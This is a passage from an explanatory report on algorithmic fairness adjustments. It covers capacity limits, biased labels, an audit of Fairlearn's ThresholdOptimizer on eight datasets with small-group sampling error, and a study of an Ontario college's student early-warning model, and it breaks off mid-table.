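| 50 | 0.53, 0.20 | 80% | 75.3% | 2.4 |
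| 100 | 0.83, 0.50 | 70% | 66.7% | 3.3 |
| 150 | 0.97, 0.80 | 60% | 58.1% | 2.9 |

With up to 25 places, parity doesn't reduce accuracy. Fifty people score 0.8, ten of them in B, so the programme can give B its 40% of the places without selecting anyone with a lower score. With 50 places, it has to replace some people in A who score 0.8 with people in B who score 0.6. Goethals and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments, where the loss of accuracy was usually largest when the number of places was close to the number an unconstrained classifier would select, which is 100 in the example.

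Rodolfa and colleagues hypothesize much the same mechanism, but their data do not confirm it. When they varied the length of the list in Johnson County, the adjustment had almost no effect on precision at any length they tried, so scarcity may not be the main reason the effect was so small. The scores may instead have been about equally informative for each group.

Accuracy is a poor measure of how much a short list has worsened, because it barely changes whatever the programme does. Each exchange can make at most two correct decisions wrong, so a programme that selects 1% of people can lose at most two points of accuracy, even if it replaces its entire list. Goethals and colleagues put the limit at one point, but they count only one of the two decisions. Precision could fall to zero, and in their experiments it sometimes changed sharply when places were few. The stable precision in the four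 programmes is therefore informative, since a short list does not guarantee it.

### When parity is expensive

Parity can lower accuracy a lot when scores are widely spaced, as the row for 50 places shows, or when base rates are very different. Suppose two groups are the same size, but 60 people need help in the first and five in the second, and the top scores are 0.8 and 0.3 respectively. Selecting the ten people with the highest scores, all from the first group, gives a precision of 80%. Equal opportunity gives the second group about two of the ten places and lowers precision to 71%, while demographic parity gives it five and lowers precision to 55%.

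Parity reduces accuracy most when the score is much less informative for one group. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and ten in each group need help. The model identifies all ten in A with certainty but can't distinguish between people in B, so everyone there scores 0.01. A programme with ten places can reach ten people in need by selecting those ten from A. Under equal opportunity, B must get about a hundred places for each one in A, so it gets 9.9 of the ten on average. The programme then reaches an average of about 0.2 people in need instead of ten.

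Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, proved that this ratio has no upper limit. In the example, it would roughly double if each group had 2,000 people instead of 1,000, with still only ten in need. Demographic parity would give each group five places and still reach about five people, so equal opportunity is the harsher requirement here, the reverse of the lender's case in the credit section. Real gaps in information are less extreme but common. For instance, a funding agency knows less about new researchers than about established ones.

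Bachmat and Livni Navon propose counting, for each group, only the people in need whom the programme could reach if it gave that group every place. That is ten people in A and 0.1 in B, so the programme reaches the same share of them in both groups by giving each group five places. They prove that the loss from using this weaker criterion is bounded.

### One threshold under a hard limit

A limit on places can also leave a fairness preference with nothing to decide. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, choose a threshold by minimizing

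α × (false negative rate) + β × (false positive rate) + γ × (gap in true positive rates)

where the false negative rate is 1 minus the true positive rate, and the weights α, β and γ express ethical priorities. If the resulting threshold would select too many people, they raise it until the selection fits the limit. They tested 9,000 configurations on income, COMPAS and hospital data. In 80.8% of them, the limit set the threshold and the weights had no effect. That figure is for a programme that can select 25% of people. The share was 98.7% at a capacity of 10% and 42.1% at a capacity of 40%.

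The result also depends on the weights tested. With α at 0.5, the capacity limit set the threshold in only 32% of cases. With α at 3 or more it always did, because putting that much weight on missed cases favours selecting more people than the programme can take.

Singh and colleagues use one common threshold for everyone because they regard group-specific thresholds as unlawful in fields such as lending and employment. This choice explains much of their result, since a common threshold that selects 25% of people allows only one list, whereas separate thresholds would still let the programme choose how to divide the places between groups. Under their rule, the fairness weight γ matters only when it makes the threshold stricter than the limit requires, which leaves places empty. On COMPAS, raising γ from 0.5 to 3 narrowed the gap in true positive rates from 0.195 to 0.164, but also lowered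 the overall rate from 0.325 to 0.262. Goethals and colleagues call deliberately leaving places unused a form of "levelling down", which achieves equality by making some people worse off.

Singh and colleagues also report that equalized odds found no more positive cases than a random list did. Their version of equalized odds must be a weak one, because in the example population with 50 places, the best equalized-odds rule finds 36% of the people in need, compared with 25% for a random list and 40% for a common threshold.

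### When the recorded outcomes are biased

Parity can also seem to reduce accuracy because the records used to measure it are wrong. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, studied data in which some members of a disadvantaged group who have the positive outcome are recorded as negative.

Suppose an employer has records on 300 people in group A and 100 in group B. Half of each group have a strong application. In both groups, 80% of those with strong applications are qualified, and so are 20% of the others. A biased assessor recorded half of B's qualified people as unqualified.

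| | A, strong | A, weak | B, strong | B, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150 | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| Qualified in fact | 120 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Recorded as qualified | 120 | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| Score learned from the records | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A threshold of 0.5 for both groups rejects everyone in B. The most accurate way to satisfy equal opportunity on the recorded outcomes is to accept the strong applications in each group, which gives both groups a true positive rate of 0.8.

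| | Common threshold | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted in A | 150 | 150 |
| Accepted in B | 0 | 50 |
| Accuracy against the records | 78.8% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy against the truth | 72.5% | 80.0% |

An employer that looked only at the records would conclude that parity had lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, when parity had raised it by 7.5.

Blum and Stangl proved a general version for models trained under the constraint. If B is at most a quarter of the population and the best possible rule is wrong for fewer than a third of people, equal opportunity recovers that rule unless the assessor mislabels every positive case. Other criteria are less reliable. Equalized odds rules out the correct decisions in the example because their false positive rates, measured against the records, are 0.2 in A and 0.4 in B. Demographic parity works in the example, but it would fail if half of B's qualified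 people were missing from the data instead of mislabelled, because the correct rule would then accept 50% of the records in A and 40% of those in B.

The proof assumes that the groups truly have equal base rates, that the best rule is equally accurate for both, and that every qualified person in B is equally likely to be mislabelled. None of this can be confirmed from the records, which would look the same if the assessor had been fair and only 25% of B were qualified. In that case, equal opportunity really would lower accuracy, from 78.8% to 76.3%. Choosing between these explanations requires outside evidence, such as a second assessment of the same people. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the theorem to other constraints, populations and forms of bias, but its general version still assumes that the most accurate rule is fair on the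 true data.

Wick and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by simulation, using demographic parity. In one experiment they treated the COMPAS outcomes as true, resampled the data so that both groups had the same base rate, and then added biased labels. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the biased labels but more accurate when measured against the original outcomes. When the researchers kept the real difference in base rates, the constraint lowered accuracy until they had added enough label bias, after which it helped. They acknowledge that the result can seem circular because it starts by assuming that the truth is fair, but it isn't entirely circular, since a rule can satisfy parity and still be useless.

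They also tested selection bias, where positive cases from one group are under-represented in the training data. Models that enforced parity on those data overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. Enforcing parity on a representative unlabelled sample avoided this.

### Tests with two sets of labels

A direct test needs both biased labels and better ones for the same people. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, used a dataset of 856 students that has both. Human annotators predicted from each student's details whether the student would succeed, and the data also record the actual outcome. Defrance and colleagues trained models on the annotators' predictions with ten fairness methods, including Cruz and Hardt's threshold method, and averaged the results over five random splits.

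Greater fairness came with lower accuracy when measured against the annotators' predictions, but with higher accuracy when measured against the students' actual results. The methods with the better trade-off on the annotators' biased labels also did worse on the actual results. A company that picks a method by testing it on biased records may therefore pick a bad one.

The dataset is small, and the bias is partly artificial. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) explains that the researchers who collected the predictions had primed the annotators, which produced a bias against male students. The paper uses the same data to test a method that models the suspected bias explicitly. This method predicted the actual results better than standard fairness methods did, although the standard methods scored better against the biased labels.

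Biased labels can distort the measured parity gap as well as accuracy. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested models that outline objects in images, after corrupting the training outlines for one group. On CelebA, as corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the measured performance gap fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0. Reducing the measured gap can therefore widen the true one. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that label bias harmed the disadvantaged group's true positive rate considerably more than underrepresentation in the data did.

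Researchers created or encouraged the bias in all these tests, so the tests show that a trade-off can reverse, but not how often it does in ordinary records. The four public programmes' records may be biased too. Johnson County's model predicts jail bookings, which depend on policing as well as behaviour, so equal true positive rates for bookings may not mean equal rates for people who need mental health care.

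### A theorem and a way of framing the problem

Some researchers treat the trade-off as a mathematical fact. A constraint removes options, so the best rule that satisfies it cannot be more accurate than the best rule overall. According to Leininger and colleagues, Menon and Williamson showed that maximum accuracy and parity coincide only when the outcome is independent of the group. These claims apply to a fixed population, fixed outcomes and a chosen criterion. They don't imply that the loss must be large, and with a limited number of places it can be zero even when base rates differ, as the example with 25 places shows.

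Others think "trade-off" is the wrong way to frame the problem. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) argues that sound mathematics can rest on unexamined assumptions, such as the idea that an equation between groups can represent fairness. On this view, choosing the most accurate rule that satisfies a formula may still perpetuate unfairness. A proof of how the accuracy and fairness measures are related cannot settle this objection, because the objection is about what those measures mean.

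The two positions are compatible, and Wick and colleagues state that the earlier theory is correct under its own assumptions. Rodolfa and colleagues make a third claim, about how much accuracy particular programmes lose. They measured the loss against recorded outcomes, so their finding does not depend on those records being biased. Another agency can check whether the finding holds for its own programme by using one past cohort to decide how to divide places among groups, then measuring precision on the next cohort.

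## One threshold tool on eight datasets: when the adjustment helps and when it harms

Rodolfa and colleagues designed their own adjustment for programmes they knew well, but many organisations will apply a ready-made tool to their own data. Nithin Narla, an independent researcher, tested one such tool on eight prediction tasks in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026). The tool was ThresholdOptimizer, from the open-source library Fairlearn. The reported gap between groups grew in 9 of 21 cases. Most of these failures came from how Narla measured the gap or fitted the thresholds, and an organisation can check for the same problems before relying on a result.

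### Twenty-one adjustments

ThresholdOptimizer is a version of Hardt and colleagues' 2016 method. According to Fairlearn's guide, it aims for exact parity, but Fairlearn 0.13.0, which Narla used, added an optional tolerance for every criterion except equalized odds.

Narla trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a gradient boosting model with default settings, then applied the tool to each. Three tasks had no random forest, so there were 21 combinations of model and task. The table shows the demographic parity gap on test records before and after the adjustment, measured between the groups with the highest and lowest rates.

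| Task | Groups | Records | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Race | 6,172 | 0.545 → 0.714 | 0.568 → 0.714 | 0.857 → 0.571 |
| Income (census) | Race | 100,000 | 0.301 → 0.348 | 0.290 → 0.193 | 0.302 → 0.373 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 18,692 | 0.329 → 0.011 | Not tested | 0.351 → 0.030 |
| Passing the bar exam, prepared differently | Race | 18,692 | 0.329 → 0.010 | 0.336 → 0.012 | 0.342 → 0.014 |
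| School results in maths | Sex | 395 | 0.212 → 0.010 | 0.235 → 0.363 | 0.237 → 0.215 |
| Heavy use of medical services | Race | 15,830 | 0.069 → 0.013 | 0.089 → 0.253 | 0.092 → 0.013 |
| Default on consumer loans | Income quartile | 100,000 | 0.018 → 0.019 | Not tested | 0.024 → 0.018 |
| Default on farm loans | Business type | 15,845 | 0.005 → 0.016 | Not tested | 0.009 → 0.031 |

The gap shrank in 9 of the 14 combinations that began above 0.2 and grew in 3 of the 4 that began below 0.05. Two of the eight tasks use the same law school data, so there are only seven independent sources. Counting the law school data once changes the 9 of 14 to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12, depending on which version is kept. Nine of the 21 adjusted models still had a gap above 0.1, which researchers often treat as the largest acceptable gap.

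In a separate set of runs, Narla set the tool to target equalized odds. The gap in error rates shrank in 15 of the 21 combinations, and three of the six failures involved random forests.

Narla proposes as a rule of thumb that the adjustment is likely to help when the original gap exceeds 0.2 and to do harm when it is below 0.05. The evidence for the lower limit is thin because it consists of four combinations from two loan datasets, where the increases were 0.001, 0.011 and 0.022. A gap that starts near zero also has little room to shrink. Correcting the measurement problems strengthens the evidence for the upper limit.

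### Gaps that depend on eight people

The COMPAS test set contained 1,235 defendants, of whom seven were Asian and one was Native American. The share flagged must be a multiple of 1/7 for the Asian defendants and either 0 or 1 for the Native American defendant. The reported gaps of 0.857, 0.714 and 0.571 are 6/7, 5/7 and 4/7, so they depend entirely on these eight people. The fall from 0.857 to 0.571, counted as one of the nine successes, could come from changing two decisions.

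The census test set had the same problem despite its 20,000 records, because one group had five people and another had 25. Narla recalculated the gaps using only groups with at least 30 test records, which excluded eight defendants and 30 census respondents.

| Model | COMPAS before | After | Census before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.385 | 0.187 | 0.301 | 0.114 |
| Random forest | 0.202 | 0.163 | 0.276 | 0.177 |
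| Gradient boosting | 0.361 | 0.200 | 0.302 | 0.078 |

All six gaps now shrank, which raised the number of successes among the large gaps from 9 of 14 to 13 of 14.

Small groups cause this problem because a rate measured on a few people can differ a lot from the group's true rate. If the true rate is p and the test set has n members of the group, the measured rate typically misses by about one standard error:

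standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose a model accepts 40% of each of two groups in the population, and the test set has 25 people from one group and 2,500 from the other.

| People in the test set | Standard error | Range that contains the measured rate about 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | √(0.24 / 25) = 0.098 | 0.21 to 0.59 |
| 2,500 | √(0.24 / 2,500) = 0.0098 | 0.38 to 0.42 |

Measuring a rate on a hundred times as many people reduces its standard error to a tenth. The measured gap between these groups will exceed 0.1 almost a third of the time, even though their true rates are equal. Requiring at least 30 people per group removes the worst cases, but the standard error with 30 people is still 0.09. A test needs about 375 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points when rates are near 40%. Comparing error rates requires even more people, because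 a true positive rate uses only the people with positive outcomes.

The formula becomes unreliable for very small groups. If a model refuses all seven people in a group, the measured rate and its estimated standard error are both 0, as if the rate were certain. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) replaces the usual approximation with Bayesian modelling for such groups.

Comparing many groups makes the error worse. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, the measure Fairlearn uses, overestimates the true gap on average. Chance raises some groups' rates and lowers others, and the measure uses only the two extremes. For six groups that all have a true rate of 40%, the expected measured gap is about 0.25 with 25 people per group and about 0.025 with 2,500.

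A common way to express the uncertainty is bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the test records and recalculates the gap each time. Lum and colleagues warn that this can fail too, because each new sample adds noise to the noise already in the data. They propose measuring the variance between groups instead, since its error is known:

expected variance between measured rates = true variance + average squared standard error

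Subtracting the last term removes the bias, and a second correction does the same for the bootstrap samples. On the Adult census data, disparities that were statistically significant under standard measures disappeared after the correction.

They also object to leaving small groups out, because this can exclude people who are already marginalised. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends reporting such groups as unresolved, along with their size and the smallest gap the test could have detected. An auditor who suspects harm can then look at other evidence, such as the features the model uses and how the organisation makes its decisions.

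### Thresholds fitted on memorised records

The fifth failure among the large gaps was the random forest on the school data, where the gap between boys and girls grew from 0.235 to 0.363. Narla chose the thresholds on the same records that trained the model, as Fairlearn's examples do. A random forest can almost memorise its training records, and this one classified all of them correctly.

Suppose, for example, that 60% of group A and 40% of group B have the positive outcome. On its training records, the forest gives scores near 0.9 to people with the positive outcome and near 0.1 to everyone else. To accept half of each group, the tool has to refuse some of A's positive cases and accept some of B's negative ones, so it sets A's threshold near 0.9 and B's near 0.1. Most new people score between these thresholds, so the rule refuses most of A and accepts most of B, although it accepted exactly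 half of each group on the training records.

Narla repeated the test with thresholds chosen on a quarter of the training records that the model had not seen.

| Data, random forest | Thresholds from training records | Thresholds from held-out records |
|---|---|---|
| School results | 0.235 → 0.363 | 0.235 → 0.007 |
| Medical services | 0.089 → 0.253 | 0.086 → 0.037 |

Both failures became improvements, but the figure of 0.007 is partly luck. If the test set was a fifth of the data, as it was for COMPAS, it had 79 students, and changing one decision could move the gap by more than two percentage points.

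But holding records back leaves fewer for training the model. For the logistic regression and gradient boosting models, which memorise less, the held-out thresholds gave smaller improvements in all four tests.

### Predicting default for 40% of borrowers

In the consumer loan data, the gradient boosting model originally flagged borrowers in the lowest income quartile as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. The adjustment brought this ratio to 0.97. The ratio alone does not show that the share of borrowers flagged also rose, from under 4% in every quartile to about 40%. Only 20% of borrowers in the data defaulted. If a flag means refusal, the adjustment would equalize treatment by refusing many more people at every income level.

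The parity constraint was probably not the main cause. Narla set the tool to maximize balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate (1 minus the false positive rate). Fairlearn maximizes plain accuracy by default, although several examples in its guide use balanced accuracy.

The change of objective moves the threshold even without a fairness constraint. Let b be the base rate in a population of N people. Flagging someone with score s raises the expected true positive rate by s/(bN) and lowers the expected true negative rate by (1 − s)/((1 − b)N). Flagging is better when

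s/b > (1 − s)/(1 − b), which means s > b

The best threshold for balanced accuracy is therefore the base rate. For loans with a 20% default rate, it is 0.2 instead of 0.5.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 borrowers have a 10% chance of default and the other 400 have a 35% chance, so that 20% default overall.

| Threshold | Borrowers flagged | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 80% | 50% |
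| 0.2 | 40% | 68% | 69% |

This lender flags 40% of borrowers and loses 12 points of accuracy without trying to treat any groups equally.

The accuracy losses in the study combine the effects of the two changes, as Narla acknowledges. In the medical data, where about 17% of people are heavy users, accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points. In the COMPAS data, where almost half of the defendants reoffended and the threshold barely needs to move, no model lost more than 3.5 points. In the second version of the law school data, gradient boosting lost 15.9 points. To find out how much of each loss was due to parity, Narla would have needed to compare the adjusted models with models that maximized balanced accuracy without a constraint.

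The change also weakens the evidence that the tool harms models that are already nearly fair. A model that flags almost nobody can have only a small gap. Flagging more people allows a larger gap and increases the sampling error. If each income quartile had 5,000 borrowers in the test set, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.014 when 40% of borrowers are flagged and 0.005 when 3% are. The gaps after adjustment were 0.018 and 0.019.

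The farm loans show a similar effect. The gradient boosting model's predicted default rate rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19% for every type of business, although only 5% of the loans defaulted. The ratio between partnerships and corporations rose from 0.65 to 1.04, close to parity, while the largest gap between business types tripled.

### Different results from the same code

Identical runs also gave different results at first, even though Narla had fixed every model's random seed, the number that determines a program's random draws. ThresholdOptimizer makes its own random draws to choose between two thresholds, and its seed is unset by default. Passing a seed to all 22 prediction calls made the results repeatable.

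Even a repeatable audit shows only one of the many possible outcomes of the random draw. In an example from Fairlearn's guide, where a model predicts whether patients will return to hospital, women who score above 0.110 are always flagged, and those who score between 0.096 and 0.110 have a 37% chance of being flagged.

A fixed seed can also disable the lottery. The same seed always produces the same sequence of draws, so a system that handles people one at a time and resets the seed for each would use the same draw for everyone. All women scoring between 0.096 and 0.110 would then get the same decision.

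### Earlier comparisons

Other fairness methods also give unstable results. In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) ran several methods, most of which change the data or the training, on five datasets. They split each dataset at random into training and test records ten times. The fairness measures varied a surprising amount between splits, and no method was best throughout. Sampling error probably explains some of this, since the smallest dataset covered 118 firefighters, which left about 39 for each test.

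Schelter, He and colleagues (2019), in *FairPrep*, also blamed the experimental design. They inspected the code and found that it chose some settings based on test-set results, did not fix the random seeds and never tuned the underlying models. In their own experiments, tuning often removed much of the variation. The objection about tuning may also apply to Narla's study, which used default settings throughout.

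The largest of these comparisons is *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). It covers 17 methods and variants, eight tasks from five datasets, and seven kinds of model, and it repeats each test 50 times. The methods significantly improved fairness in 46% of cases and significantly reduced predictive performance in 53%. In 25% of the individual runs, fairness and performance both got worse.

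Equalized odds adjustment improved fairness in more than half of its cases, but it was also among the three methods that most often reduced performance. One likely reason is that the version tested uses yes-or-no predictions instead of scores. Calibrated equalized odds is the method from the Broward County section that withholds some people's scores. One variant of it improved fairness in only 23% of cases and made both fairness and performance worse in 68% of runs. The method targets a single measure of error, which helps explain this result, because Chen and colleagues judged every method on four fairness measures.

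The same contrast appears in *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026), which tests models trained on synthetic records. An organisation may publish such records in place of real ones to protect privacy. The generator adds noise to limit how much any one person's data can affect the result, a guarantee called differential privacy. The noise can also widen the gaps between groups.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi used four datasets, three kinds of model and 20 random seeds. Equalized odds adjustment consistently reduced the gaps at every level of privacy, with a limited loss of accuracy. Reject option classification, which changes decisions close to the threshold in favour of the disadvantaged group, did the same. The effect of calibrated equalized odds was erratic and depended on the dataset and the fairness measure.

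On average across all the methods tested, adding a fairness method to a model trained on synthetic data reduced the gap in true positive rates by 12 points and the demographic parity gap by 9 points, but increased the difference in accuracy between groups by 2 points. The better of the two stable post-processing methods was also compared with other types of method on a score that weights accuracy and fairness equally. In 73% of comparisons it beat the best method that changes the data, and in 79% it beat the best method that changes the training.

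This benchmark avoids several problems in Narla's study. Each dataset has only two groups, the post-processing methods use a separate fifth of the data, and the results are averaged over many seeds. The separate records were real, so the privacy guarantee did not cover them. However, Angelozzi and Arcolezi reached the same conclusions when they used private synthetic records for this step too.

None of these comparisons can identify the best method for a new task. Defrance, Bied and colleagues argue in *BiMi Sheets* (2025) that no general ranking is possible because what counts as bias depends on the setting.

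### A checking procedure

The failures suggest a short set of checks for any threshold adjustment.

1. **Count the people behind each rate.** *Same Model, Different People* (2026) required at least 100 test records per group, and for error rates also at least 30 people with each outcome. Report smaller groups as unresolved.
2. **Calculate an interval for the original gap.** In the example population from the opening section, the gap of 0.40 between two groups of 100 has a standard error of 0.065, so a 95% interval runs from 0.27 to 0.53.
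3. **Use three separate sets of records.** Train the model on one, choose the thresholds on another and measure the result on the third.
4. **Keep the objective the same.** Compare the adjusted model with an unconstrained one that maximizes the same measure.
5. **Look at every group's rate before and after.** A gap or ratio alone can hide a large change for everyone.
6. **Repeat the test with several seeds and splits.** Record the seeds, and report how much the results vary.

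The interval then helps to choose among the four options listed in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026): reduce the gap, monitor it, collect more data or do nothing. If the whole interval lies above the tolerated limit, an adjustment is worth testing. If the whole interval lies below it, the model can stay as it is, with further checks when the population changes. If the interval includes the limit, the organisation needs more data, because a verdict either way may not last. In *Same Model, Different People*, running the same models under different numerical settings changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose interval included the limit of 0.05, and none of the 43 whose interval excluded it.

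## A college's purchased early warning system: who bears the errors

A parity gap is the difference between two rates, so it can shrink while both rates get worse. Detecting this requires looking at the errors in each group, as Kelly McConvey and three colleagues did for a college in Ontario, Canada, in *Fairness Theatre*. They tried six ways of adjusting a model that predicts which new students will finish their programme. None improved the results consistently, and two widened a gap they were supposed to close. However, much of the trouble came from how the researchers implemented the methods, and one correction they tested narrowed every gap between domestic and international students.

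### A stand-in for the vendor's model

The college bought a platform that selects and trains models automatically, and college staff could see little of how the resulting model worked. Advisers use its predictions to decide which students to contact. McConvey and colleagues could not experiment on the model in use, so they trained a gradient boosting model of the same general type on the college's records and treated it as a black box.

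They used 168,550 records of first-semester students, with 46 features known at enrolment, and trained separate models for domestic and international students. They used half the records to train the models and a quarter to calibrate the scores and set up the interventions. The results come from the remaining 42,138 records.

The positive outcome is finishing the programme within the permitted time. Withdrawal, academic failure and transfer to another institution count as negative outcomes. Below, "struggling" describes any student with a negative outcome, including those who only transferred.

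### What an error means to an adviser

The positive decision here is a prediction of success, so no adviser contacts the student. A false positive is therefore a struggling student whom the model doesn't flag. A false negative is a successful student whom the model does flag, which takes up an adviser's time and may make the student feel singled out. Equal opportunity here concerns only students who would have finished anyway.

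Before any fairness adjustment, the model flagged 24% of domestic students and 8% of international students. The published rates imply that about 80% of flagged students in each group did struggle. But the model missed 44% of struggling domestic students and 56% of struggling international students, a pattern similar to the one in Broward County. About 84% of international students finish, compared with 66% of domestic students, so their scores are higher and a smaller share of those who struggle fall below the threshold.

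Which group is worse off depends on the type of error. Successful domestic students are more likely to be flagged unnecessarily (8% versus 2%), while struggling international students are more likely to get no help.

Calibration had already changed these figures more than most of the interventions did. The training data included synthetic records added for the rarer outcome, which made the raw scores overstate students' risk. With the raw scores, the model flagged more students, so it missed only 37% of struggling domestic students and 41% of struggling international students.

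### Six interventions

The table shows the errors by residency. Each cell in the middle columns gives the domestic rate, then the international rate. The last column follows from the groups' rates and sizes.

| Method | Struggling students missed | Successful students flagged | All students flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 44%, 56% | 8%, 2% | 18% |
| One tuned threshold (GetFair) | 50%, 56% | 5%, 2% | 15% |
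| Decoupled classifiers | 44%, 56% | 8%, 2% | 18% |
| Bias scores | 44%, 55% | 8%, 2% | 18% |
| Reject option | 38%, 58% | 12%, 2% | 20% |
| Counterfactual correction | 44%, 77% | 8%, 1% | 16% |
| Equal-rate thresholds | 16%, 9% | 37%, 50% | 54% |

Tuning one common threshold changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The gap in predicted success between men and women fell from 11 points to 10, and the residency gap fell from 16 to 12. The residency gap narrowed because the tuning removed the flags of about 940 domestic students, roughly 500 of whom were struggling.

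The decoupled classifiers were separate logistic regressions for each group, with the model's score as their only input. They changed 23 predictions when students were grouped by age and none when they were grouped by gender or residency. This is unsurprising, because recalibrating scores that are already calibrated has little effect and isn't designed to produce parity.

With equal-rate thresholds, the system predicted success for about half of each group. It flagged about 86% of all struggling students, up from 53%, but also some 13,500 successful ones. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. The researchers chose the 50% target themselves, though. Predicting success for 82% of each group would keep the original number of flags but move about 1,600 of them from domestic to international students.

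### Reject option classification

Faisal Kamiran, Asim Karim and Xiangliang Zhang introduced reject option classification in 2012. *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control* (Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues, 2018) gives a fuller account. They assume that prejudice mostly affects borderline cases, which makes past decisions near the boundary the least trustworthy. For example, an admissions committee that is biased against women can turn away a borderline female applicant, but would find it hard to turn away an outstanding one.

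A classifier with a "reject option" may decline to label a case it is unsure about. The fairness method labels those cases by group instead:

1. Choose a limit θ between 0.5 and 1.
2. Treat a case as uncertain if its score lies between 1 − θ and θ.
3. Give uncertain cases the positive decision if they belong to the disadvantaged group and the negative decision otherwise.
4. Leave all other decisions alone.

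With θ = 0.6, the uncertain scores run from 0.4 to 0.6. The result is the same as using a threshold of 0.4 for the disadvantaged group and 0.6 for everyone else. Kamiran and colleagues also express this as a difference in harm. For the disadvantaged group, a wrong refusal counts θ/(1 − θ) times as much as a wrong acceptance, which here is 1.5 times. Accepting someone with score s is then better when 1 − s < 1.5s, or s > 0.4.

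The method moves both thresholds by the same distance, so it can match the most accurate rule for demographic parity only when the groups are the same size.

The width of the band also needs tuning. In the example population from the opening section, θ = 0.6 accepts 40 people in A and 60 in B, which turns a gap of 0.40 in A's favour into one of 0.20 in B's favour. AIF360, IBM's open-source fairness library, tries 50 band widths at each of 100 thresholds. By default it keeps the combination with the best balanced accuracy among those with a demographic parity gap of at most 0.05.

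The adjustment depends on correctly identifying the disadvantaged group. If the lender in the example mistook A for the disadvantaged group, it would accept 90 people in A and 10 in B, and the gap would double to 0.80.

### Help for the group that was ahead

In the college's case, McConvey and colleagues set θ to 0.6 and had the program treat the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. For residency, that group was international students, whom the model already predicted to succeed more often. The gap in predicted success grew from 16 points to 21.

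The counterfactual correction relied on the same assumption. It estimates how a prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, then replaces the predictions estimated to be most biased. It changed the predictions for 706 students, all international. About 580 of them were struggling, and they made up almost half of the struggling international students the model had flagged.

Neither original method assumes that the disadvantaged group is the smaller one. In Kamiran and colleagues' experiments it was the larger group in three of four datasets, and AIF360 requires the user to name both groups. The counterfactual method, from *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness*, also starts from a named group. It then adjusts the number of candidates for correction until the ratio between the groups' positive rates is acceptable. The college version used a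 fixed cut-off instead, so the program did not detect when the gap between those rates grew.

McConvey and colleagues then reran both methods, defining the disadvantaged group as the one with the lowest rate of predicted success. The table shows the residency gaps under the reject option, in percentage points.

| Gap between domestic and international students | No adjustment | Smaller group favoured | Lower-rate group favoured |
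|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to succeed | 16 | 21 | 9 |
| True positive rate | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| False positive rate | 12 | 20 | 4 |

All three gaps narrowed, and accuracy fell by only about 0.4 points, calculated from the published rates. But the correction removed flags from roughly 500 struggling domestic students, while adding them for about 280 struggling international students.

The counterfactual method changed nothing in the rerun. McConvey and colleagues conclude that the idea of a disadvantaged minority is built into their version of the procedure. A simpler explanation may be a reversed sign in the bias score. The original score measures how much a member of the disadvantaged group would gain from belonging to the other group. The college version reverses the subtraction, so it selects students whose own group raises their predicted chance of success. If being international raises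 that chance, domestic students get low bias scores and none reaches the cut-off.

### Forty-two students

The college's data combined non-binary students, those who declined to answer and those with missing data into one "unknown gender" category. The test records included 42 of these students, of whom 18 finished and 24 did not. The classifier correctly predicted that 12 of the 18 would finish, a true positive rate of 0.67 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.88), compared with 0.97 for women and 0.93 for men. Three methods raised this to 13 students, a rate of 0.72.

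McConvey and colleagues conclude that no method served this group. But before any adjustment, the group did comparatively well on the error they consider more harmful. The model missed 29% of the group's struggling students, compared with 56% of struggling women and 41% of struggling men. This comparison is also uncertain because the group has only 24 people.

The tiny group of unknown-gender students probably also distorted the results for everyone else. The researchers set the bias-score method to keep the gap in true positive rates by gender to at most 0.05. The gap between men and women was already only 0.035, so the limit seems to have applied to the unknown-gender students as well. To meet it, the method removed 4,842 flags, about 3,400 of them from struggling students.

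The method had no better way to meet the limit because the code estimated each student's gender from the success score alone, even though the college records gender. Any two students with the same score therefore got the same decision, and the adjustment amounted to a more lenient rule for everyone.

None of the six methods handles two attributes together, such as age and residency. *The more the merrier* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) combines attributes into a single yes-or-no label, for example by counting people as disadvantaged if they belong to either of two groups, or only if they belong to both. The first option doesn't distinguish people who belong to both groups from those who belong to one, and the second can leave very few people to measure.

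### Whether the dashboard misleads

McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for adjustments that make the measures on an institution's dashboard converge while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse. Their clearest example is the bias-score method.

| Measure | Women before | Men before | Women after | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
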